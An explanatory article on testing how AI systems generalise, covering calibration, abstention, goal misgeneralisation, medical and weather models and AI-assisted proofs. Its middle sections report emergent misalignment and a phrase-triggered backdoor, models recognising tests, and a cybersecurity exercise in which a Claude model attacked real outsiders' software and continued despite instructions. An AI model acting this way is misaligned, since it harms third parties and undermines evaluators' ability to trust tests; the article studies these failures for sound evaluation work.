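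Guessing at random among the four options and always stating 25 percent confidence would give an expected Brier score of 0.1875. Five of the 15 models did worse. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worst, at 0.367, although it was one of Google's newest models. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, both at 0.103.

One human volunteer, who had internet access and a minute per question, scored 0.105. The volunteer answered 70.5 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 82.7 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. If each had stated their overall accuracy as their confidence in every answer, the volunteer would have scored 0.208 and Gemini 0.143. The volunteer was therefore better at telling which answers were likely to be wrong, though one person is a small sample.

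The stronger models usually stated 25 percent confidence on the unknowable questions but were right much more often than that. Some of these questions were apparently easier to guess than their designers intended.

ConfidenceBench does not compare familiar questions with unfamiliar ones, so it cannot show how distribution shift affects calibration. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), a position paper, cites earlier evidence that language models' self-assessments are less reliable under shift. There is much less direct evidence on current models than on image classifiers.

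A model's stated confidence can also leave out information the model has. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes models with 3 to 9 billion parameters that stated near-maximum confidence more than 90 percent of the time, whether they were right or wrong. The probabilities such models assigned to possible next words distinguished right answers from wrong ones much better than their stated confidence did.

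*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar gap inside the network. One pattern of internal activity tracked whether the answer was right, and another tracked the confidence the model would state. When a model solved a problem and rated its confidence in the same response, the two patterns pointed in largely opposite directions, with a similarity of $-0.63$ on a scale from $-1$ to 1. Adjusting the stated confidence to match the internal estimate improved calibration four- to sevenfold. This adjustment requires access to the model's internal activity.

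### Unanswerable questions

Sometimes the right response is not to answer. If a question says that a train travelled 120 miles and asks for its speed, a good reply points out that the travel time is missing. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on 20 datasets that cover missing information, false premises, outdated facts and questions whose answers are unknown. Larger models were hardly better at declining to answer. Training models to reason made them 24 percent worse at this on average, and worse even in mathematics and science, the subjects such training focuses on.

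One likely reason is that practice problems nearly always have an answer, so unanswerable questions fall outside the training distribution. A model rewarded only for correct answers also gains nothing by declining. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models represented internally whether a question was solvable but often failed to say when it wasn't. Poor performance at declining may therefore hide some competence, in the previous section's sense, at recognising when to decline.

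These results are for models from 2025 or earlier. In ConfidenceBench, the stronger 2026 models did signal that they were guessing on the unknowable questions, but the prompt had asked for a probability. A user who just asks the question may not be told that the answer is a guess.

### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a simple video game in which a character starts at the left and tries to reach a coin while avoiding monsters and pits. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent (a system that chooses actions) to play the game. The agent earned 10 points for touching the coin and nothing for anything else. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end.

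In goal misgeneralisation, an agent remains skilful in a new setting but pursues a goal other than the intended one. For example, the rules "go to the coin" and "go right" can both fit the training data, just as two rules do in Marcus's copying task.

Moving the coin reveals a problem, but the average reward doesn't show what kind. Suppose two agents each play 100 levels with the coin placed at random.

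| Outcome | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Collects the coin | 30 | 30 |
| Dies or gets stuck | 70 | 0 |
| Reaches the end without the coin | 0 | 70 |

Agents A and B both average 3 points a level, but A has lost its skill, while B has kept its skill and pursues the wrong goal. B would score full marks on a test of skill alone, such as how often an agent survives to the end. Langosco and colleagues argue that B's kind of failure may be more dangerous, because a capable agent can cause much worse outcomes than an incompetent one.

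They also proposed a way to tell the two failures apart from the path $\tau$ that an agent takes. Let $p(\tau\mid R)$ be the probability of the path for an agent that pursues goal $R$, and $\eta(R)$ the prior probability of that goal. Then

$$p_{\text{agent}}(\tau)=\sum_R p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta(R).$$

A similar sum, $p_{\text{device}}(\tau)$, covers systems that react to each situation without pursuing a goal. A low-reward failure counts as goal misgeneralisation if $p_{\text{agent}}$ is larger than $p_{\text{device}}$. In a small grid world, one agent walked efficiently to where the goal used to be. Its path had a negative log probability of 14.1 as goal-directed behaviour and 30 as undirected behaviour, where lower means more probable. An agent that got stuck had values of 72 and 69, respectively. In larger environments, these sums are infeasible to calculate.

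"Go right" was a guess about what the agent had learned, and "go to the end wall" would also fit its behaviour. To test this, Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable. The agent reached it 114 times and ran straight through every time. But the part of the network that estimates future reward gave its highest value just in front of the wall, so different parts of the same network had learned different substitutes for the coin.

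In another experiment, an agent learned to find a yellow line in a maze. When it then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89 percent of the time. Its training did not establish whether colour or shape mattered, so whether this counts as a failure depends on what the designers wanted.

More varied training helps. Placing the coin at random in only 2 percent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem in CoinRun. In a later replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), spreading the coins over the last fifth of each level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) reports success with an agent that kept learning on the altered levels without any reward. The first two remedies require designers to notice beforehand that the coin and the end of the level always go together. Such a pattern is easy to notice in a game with one coin, but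 much harder in a language model used for thousands of tasks.

### Trustworthiness suites

Some evaluators combine many tests into one suite. DecodingTrust, published by Boxin Wang and colleagues in 2023, tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eight topics, including toxic language, privacy, fairness and OOD robustness. In its OOD tests, the models judged film reviews rewritten in unusual styles, such as Shakespearean English, and answered questions about events after their training data ended. In some versions, the models could choose "I don't know". TrustLLM, from 2024, compared 16 language models on more than 30 datasets. Its OOD tests used recent datasets that the models were less likely to have seen, and requests that required outside tools.

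The OOD tests in both suites mostly check whether the model answers correctly or acknowledges a limit. Separate tests cover conduct, such as fairness and privacy. A model could do well on both kinds of test and still behave badly when an unfamiliar situation makes its instructions hard to follow. Both suites also consist mainly of short exchanges, while current models often work as agents for hours. A failure like the one in CoinRun may appear only after many actions, when an obstacle blocks the expected way of finishing a task.

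### Narrow training with broad effects

In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that training a language model on one narrow task can change its conduct on unrelated ones. They further trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant responding to coding requests with insecure code and not mentioning the flaw. They then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to programming. On eight selected questions, about 20 percent of its answers were misaligned, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave almost no such answers. The team called this effect emergent misalignment.

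The effect was larger on the eight questions than on a wider set that the team had fixed in advance, where the rate was about 6 percent.

In a control experiment, the training examples contained the same insecure code, but the user asked for it for a legitimate reason, such as a class on computer security. A model trained on these examples showed almost no misalignment. The misalignment therefore depended on the apparent intention behind the code as well as the code itself. Later in 2025, OpenAI researchers found that training on a few hundred examples of good conduct could largely reverse the misalignment.

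Betley and colleagues also trained a model to write insecure code only when the request contained a certain phrase. Without the phrase, fewer than 1 in 1,000 of its answers to the eight questions were misaligned, but with it about half were. An evaluator who did not know the phrase would have judged the model well behaved. Tests of coding skill would not reveal emergent misalignment either, so a model that has been trained further needs new tests of its conduct, including on subjects far from the new training material.

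### Models that recognise a test

Moving the coin in CoinRun works as a test because the agent can't tell that it is being tested. A language model's training data includes a lot of text about AI evaluations, and the model may behave better when it recognises a test. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reported in April 2026 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had been far better than earlier Anthropic models at recognising tests, and that Claude Mythos Preview appeared to be better still.

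This problem affected an investigation by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation. In July 2026, AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise with internet access and without the usual safeguards. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst case, it tried to get malicious code into a stranger's software project. AISI found no real-world harm.

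Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed that case in a simulation, starting just before the model submitted the code. They added as many as 16 pieces of information to the model's notes indicating that the project's maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said, if asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16. When they also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 runs. Testing a model only by asking what it ought to do can therefore be very misleading about what it will do.

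The AISI team then tested eight models on 100 new simulated exercises, with two to five runs of each. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main reason stated in its written reasoning when it stopped short. Each company's models are listed from oldest to newest.

| Model | Attempted delivery | Main reason for stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
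| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |

Anthropic's models after Mythos 5 misbehaved much less, while OpenAI's models misbehaved more often with each release. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 both had a misbehaviour rate of 0 percent, but GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because of practical obstacles, so it might behave worse where an attack is easier.

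The newer Anthropic models also wrote much more often that they might be in an alignment test, which checks whether a model acts as intended. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2 percent of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues could not determine whether the newer models were better aligned or just better at recognising the test.

A simple calculation shows how recognition limits what a low score can prove. Let $r$ be the share of runs in which a model recognises the test, $m_r$ its rate of misconduct in those runs, and $m_u$ its rate in the others. The observed rate is

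$$m=r\,m_r+(1-r)\,m_u,\qquad\text{so}\qquad m_u\le\frac{m}{1-r}.$$

Mythos 5 misbehaves in 60 percent of runs ($m=0.60$) and recognises the test in 2 percent ($r=0.02$), so its rate of misbehaviour in unrecognised runs must be between 59 and 61 percent. If a newer model misbehaved in 1 percent of runs and recognised the test in 90 percent, its rate in the other runs could be as high as 10 percent. If it recognised the test in 99 percent of runs, its rate in the rest could be anywhere from 0 to 100 percent.

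Models may also recognise a test more often than their written reasoning shows. When asked afterwards what the exercise was for, Mythos 5 said it was at least partly an alignment test in 45 percent of cases, though the question itself may have prompted the idea. With $r=0.45$, its rate of misbehaviour in unrecognised runs could be anywhere in a much wider range, from 27 to 100 percent. Even the low end means the model misbehaves often, so recognition weakens a bad result far less than it would a good one.

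A low rate on one test may also not hold on another. Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and GPT-5.5 almost never attempted an attack in the new exercises, but they often continued the attack already under way in the replayed incident. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that in a separate Anthropic assessment, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30 percent of simulated runs, down from roughly 80 percent for Mythos 5. Both assessments found an improvement, but their rates for Mythos 5.1 differ by a factor of about 100. The settings and definitions also differed, so neither figure can be used to estimate how often the model would misbehave in ordinary use.

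Models may also suspect that their surroundings are fake, which can bias a test in the opposite direction, because a model that thinks nobody can get hurt may behave worse than it would in reality. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89 percent of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, so its 32 percent may be too high. But OpenAI has also found models reasoning about being in a simulation in 0.76 percent of its internal traffic from real use, and Mythos 5 wrongly described a real person as simulated during the July incident. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat misconduct as important evidence even when the model reasons that the setting is simulated.

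## Evidence from systems in use

Benchmark designers choose their test cases, but a system in use faces whatever patients or storms come along, including kinds that no designer thought of. Researchers have less control over these cases, so it is often harder to tell why a system succeeded or failed.

### X-rays from three sources

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, studied the kind of classifier that can recognise a hospital by a metal token. They used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a classifier scores a random scan with pneumonia higher than a random scan without it. AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect classifier.

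A pneumonia classifier trained on scans from NIH and Mount Sinai had an AUC of 0.931 on new scans from those two sources combined and 0.815 on scans from Indiana. Within each training hospital, it ranked patients no better than it did in Indiana, with an AUC of 0.733 on the NIH scans alone and 0.805 on the Mount Sinai scans alone. Combining the two sources inflated the score because 34.2 percent of Mount Sinai's scans counted as pneumonia, compared with 1.2 percent of NIH's.

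A short calculation shows how much the hospital alone reveals. Let $u$ be the share of the pneumonia scans that come from Mount Sinai, and $v$ the share of the other scans that do. A program that ignores the lungs and ranks every Mount Sinai scan above every NIH scan, with ties counting as half, has

$$\text{AUC}=\tfrac12+\tfrac12(u-v).$$

In the mixed test, $u$ was about 0.92 and $v$ about 0.20, which gives 0.86. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for a program of this kind.

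A separate network correctly identified the source hospital for more than 99.9 percent of scans from NIH and Mount Sinai. Covering the token would not have prevented this. The researchers divided NIH scans into 49 regions, and on average 36 of those regions were each enough to identify the source with at least 95 percent confidence.

That result shows that the scans contain information about which hospital they came from, but not that the pneumonia classifier used it. To test whether it did, Zech and colleagues built five sets of 20,000 patients. The overall rate of pneumonia was the same in every set, but the rates at the two hospitals varied from set to set.

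| Pneumonia rate, NIH | Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai | AUC, same two hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The more strongly a scan's hospital of origin predicted pneumonia in the training data, the higher the classifiers scored at the hospitals they were trained on and the lower they scored in Indiana. This is strong evidence that the classifiers used the hospital as a shortcut. The size of the drop in Indiana is uncertain because only 39 of the 3,807 scans there showed pneumonia.

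Testing on old scans from a new hospital is a retrospective validation. It rules out memorised scans as the reason for a good score, and it can expose a shortcut that works only at the original hospitals, but not one that works at every hospital. Zech and colleagues give the example of a collapsed lung, which doctors treat by inserting a chest tube. A classifier that looks for the tube could do well on old scans from any hospital, yet miss new patients who have no tube because they haven't been diagnosed.

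### The Epic sepsis score

In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells records software to hospitals, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but University of Michigan researchers found an AUC of 0.63 when they checked the model on nearly 40,000 hospital stays, according to the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The model raised an alert for nearly one patient in five, and only 12 percent of those patients had sepsis. It also missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases, as Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) report in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools*.

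This gap comes partly from the change of hospital and partly from a change in how the predictions were judged. Epic's developers had identified sepsis from billing records and dated its onset to the moment a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The model could therefore score well by picking out patients whom doctors already suspected of having sepsis. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of US health agencies and excluded scores produced after a clinician had intervened.

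Differences between hospitals within one study are easier to interpret. Patel and colleagues pooled results from 11 sites and got an AUC of 0.65. Nine of those sites came from a single study, where the AUC ranged from 0.54, barely better than guessing, to 0.72. A change of definition is unlikely to explain that range. The two hospitals with the lowest AUCs also had the highest rates of sepsis, at about 12 percent.

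Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. Its AUC was 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original on the same visits. The study was prospective, meaning the model scored patients before anyone knew which of them would develop sepsis.

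Each health system had first tuned the new version on its own past patients, so the study does not show how well an untuned copy would perform. Even after tuning, the same score could not be used as the alert threshold everywhere. To catch 60 percent of sepsis cases, one health system had to raise an alert at a score of 14 out of 100, and another at 37. At these thresholds, between 13 and 26 percent of the patients with an alert had sepsis.

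A model in use can also change the data that researchers judge it by. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having a suspected infection if doctors ordered a culture and gave antibiotics. An alert might prompt doctors to do both, so a false alarm could enter the records as sepsis. The researchers think this effect was limited, because the hospitals had already been getting alerts from the old version and the recorded rate of sepsis did not change when the new one arrived.

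Nor does the study show whether the alerts saved lives, which would require comparable patients whose doctors did not receive them.

### A randomised trial of breast screening

A Swedish trial made that kind of comparison for AI in breast screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on 105,934 women randomly assigned to screening with or without AI. Without AI, two radiologists read every scan. In the other group, an AI system sent low-risk scans to one radiologist and high-risk scans to two, and marked suspicious areas. *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (Hall, 2026) identifies the system as Transpara 1.7.0.

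The trial counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnosed after a clear scan and either before the next screening or within two years of the last one. Sensitivity is the share of all cancers that screening found, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom screening cleared. The counts in the table come from ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026).

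| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Gommers and colleagues mainly aimed to check that using AI, which reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44 percent, did not lead to many more missed cancers. They had decided in advance to accept a rate of interval cancers up to 20 percent higher than without AI. The rate was 12 percent lower, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 35 percent lower to 18 percent higher, so AI-supported screening passed. But a small increase is also compatible with the data, so the result does not establish the claim in ecancer's report that AI reduced interval cancers.

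The higher sensitivity also needs careful interpretation. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. If most of the extra cancers would otherwise have caused symptoms within two years, the number of interval cancers should have fallen by much more. Some of the extra cancers would probably have been found at the next screening, and some might never have caused harm.

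The trial assigned women to AI at random, so differences between patients or hospitals are unlikely to explain the results. It also measured what happened when radiologists worked with the system, which a test of the AI alone would not show. An accurate system can still do harm if radiologists trust it too much, and it does little good if they ignore it.

However, the trial is limited evidence of generalisation. The AI's developers had used more than 200,000 examinations from over ten countries, so the Swedish scans may have closely resembled its training data. The trial covered one country, one AI system and one type of scanner, and the radiologists were moderately to highly experienced. These limits matter little to the Swedish clinics that took part, since the trial tested the system on their own patients, but a clinic with different scanners has less reason to rely on the results.

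### Storms stronger than any in the training data

Weather researchers can test a model on conditions they removed from its training data. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025), Y. Qiang Sun and colleagues did this with FourCastNet, an AI forecasting model. They trained one version on all the weather data from 1979 to 2015. For another, they removed every tropical cyclone of Category 3 or above, and for others, only those in the North Atlantic or only those in the western Pacific. They then tested all the versions on Category 5 cyclones, the strongest kind, from 2018 to 2023.

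The version trained without strong cyclones could not forecast the Category 5 storms accurately. The versions trained on strong cyclones in other oceans had some success. FourCastNet could apparently generalise from strong storms in one ocean to those in another, but not from weak storms to very strong ones. All the versions forecast global weather about equally well, so an average score would have hidden the difference.

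The hurricane specialist Michael Lowry reports much more encouraging results from the 2026 season in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (September 2026). Lowry says that up to 6 September, Google DeepMind's model predicted storms' paths better than the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts, by as much as 30 percent five days ahead, and predicted their strength about as well.

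The two results are compatible because DeepMind's model was trained on records that include many strong hurricanes, whereas Sun's team had removed such storms from its training data. DeepMind's largest advantage was also in predicting paths, which depend heavily on the winds around a storm. Those winds may resemble those in the training data even when the storm is unusually strong.

A seasonal average can also hide a failure on a rare storm. Suppose a season has 20 storms and the official forecasts are equally accurate for all of them. If an AI model's error is 30 percent smaller than theirs on 19 storms and twice as large on the other, its average error is still 23.5 percent smaller. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) tested Pangu-Weather, an AI model, on storms from 2020 to 2024. Pangu-Weather predicted paths better than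 physics-based models overall, but did worse on rare typhoons that turned suddenly, such as Khanun in 2023.

*Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) tested three newer models, including DeepMind's FGN, on 178 tropical cyclones. These models give a range of possible outcomes, so the study used a score that takes the whole range into account. If $X$ and $X'$ are two independent draws from the forecast and $y$ is what happened, the score is

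$$\text{CRPS}=\mathbb{E}|X-y|-\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}|X-X'|,$$

where lower is better. Suppose the wind reaches 60 metres per second. A forecast that says 50 for certain scores 10, but one that gives 50 and 70 equal chances scores 5, because it admits its uncertainty. Two of the AI models are in operational use, and both improved on a leading physics-based system by a larger percentage near cyclones than over the globe as a whole.

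However, the models' predicted storm strengths stayed close to those in ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather, even after further training on a different source. The range of storms in the training data may therefore still limit what these models predict, as Sun's experiment would suggest.

A live forecast has an advantage over any private test set because nobody can train a model on a storm that has not happened yet. But if no hurricane in a season is stronger than those on record, the season's results cannot show how well a model would predict a stronger one. Researchers can get some evidence sooner by withholding strong storms from a model's training data and then testing the model on them.

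### Proofs of open problems

In autumn 2026, AI models helped settle several famous open problems, including two in theoretical computer science. The models cannot have copied the solutions, because nobody had solved these problems before.

The 3SUM problem asks whether any three of $n$ given numbers add up to zero, and the textbook method takes time proportional to $n^2$. The all-pairs shortest paths problem asks for the shortest route between every two points in a network of $n$ points, and the textbook method takes time proportional to $n^3$. Researchers had long assumed that no method could lower either exponent, and had used this assumption to argue that many other problems are hard. Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, refuted both hypotheses with methods whose exponents are 1.9992 and 2.9995. The result matters because any lower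 exponent was thought impossible, although for a million numbers the lower 3SUM exponent reduces the running time by only about 1 percent, before counting the new method's overhead.

Claude discovered the main algorithm. An Anthropic employee had asked an internal research version of Claude to check and improve cryptographic constructions that relied on a related problem being hard. The model instead found a faster algorithm for that problem. It wrote 16 million tokens (short pieces of text) in the session, without any human input. Alman and Vassilevska Williams then simplified and strengthened the result and worked out further consequences. After they finished the paper, an Anthropic model checked its main results in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step of a proof.

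Claude's algorithm combines known ideas in a new way, as systems must do in tests of compositional generalisation, but here nobody knew beforehand that a successful combination existed. Both problems reduce to calculating selected entries in the product of two long, thin tables of numbers. Calculating the whole product wastes time on entries that nobody needs, while calculating the selected entries one by one is also slow. The algorithm adapts a method that Don Coppersmith published in 1982 to perform only the operations the selected entries require. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other methods and failed.

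Work on the Riemann hypothesis involved more human guidance. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and limits how far the number of primes below a given value can differ from a standard estimate. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on 20 November 2026 that he and Claude had proved it. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge steered the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

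The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean code. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians confirmed it with several proof-checking programs. People cannot yet follow the proof. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and that he called it unreadable. The computer check establishes that the theorem is true but reveals little about how closely the proof's steps resemble earlier mathematics.

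These cases refute the claim that language models can only repeat solutions from their training data. The 3SUM result is the clearer evidence about the model itself, because nobody guided the session. Neither case shows how often such attempts fail. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $N$ independent attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^N.$$

Even with a success rate of 1 in 1,000, a company that made 3,000 attempts would have a 95 percent chance of getting at least one proof to announce. Alman and Vassilevska Williams report the length of the successful session, but not how many other sessions failed.

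Mathematicians can also use a computer to check proofs and discard the invalid ones. A doctor who asks a model about one patient usually has no such check, so a success rate that would be remarkable in mathematics could be useless in a clinic. Success on hard problems also does not guarantee success on easier ones, as the questions about Alice's friends showed.

### Choosing between kinds of evidence

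A solved problem is evidence of the same kind as a case report, which describes one event without giving the number of attempts behind it. The table compares this kind of evidence with the others.

| Evidence | Question it answers best | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Case report | Can the system ever do this? | How often it fails |
| Retrospective validation | How accurate is it on past cases from a new place? | What happens when people act on its answers |
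| Prospective forecasting | How accurate is it on events after its training? | Rare events that did not occur |
| Randomised trial | Does using it improve results here? | Other places, equipment and versions |

A randomised trial is the best of these for deciding whether to adopt a system, but the others can be better for different questions. One well-documented case is enough to refute a claim that something never happens, such as the claim that AI cannot find new proofs or that a certain agent never harms outsiders. To find out whether a forecasting model can extrapolate to stronger storms, researchers learn more by retraining it with strong storms left out of the data than by comparing its average accuracy with a forecaster's.

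Trials also take a long time. The Swedish trial enrolled its first women in April 2021 and published its full results in January 2026, partly because interval cancers take up to two years to appear. Developers may replace a language model several times in that period, and evidence about one version does not automatically apply to the next. Trials of rare outcomes also need many participants, and even with about 106,000 women, the Swedish trial could not settle whether AI reduced interval cancers.

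Silent testing is quicker. The new model runs on live cases, but staff do not see its answers, so it cannot influence their decisions or the records that researchers later use to judge it. Wong and colleagues would have preferred to test both versions of the sepsis model this way, but the hospitals relied on the alerts for patient care. Silent testing can show whether a model is accurate enough to justify a trial, but not whether doctors would make better decisions with its help.
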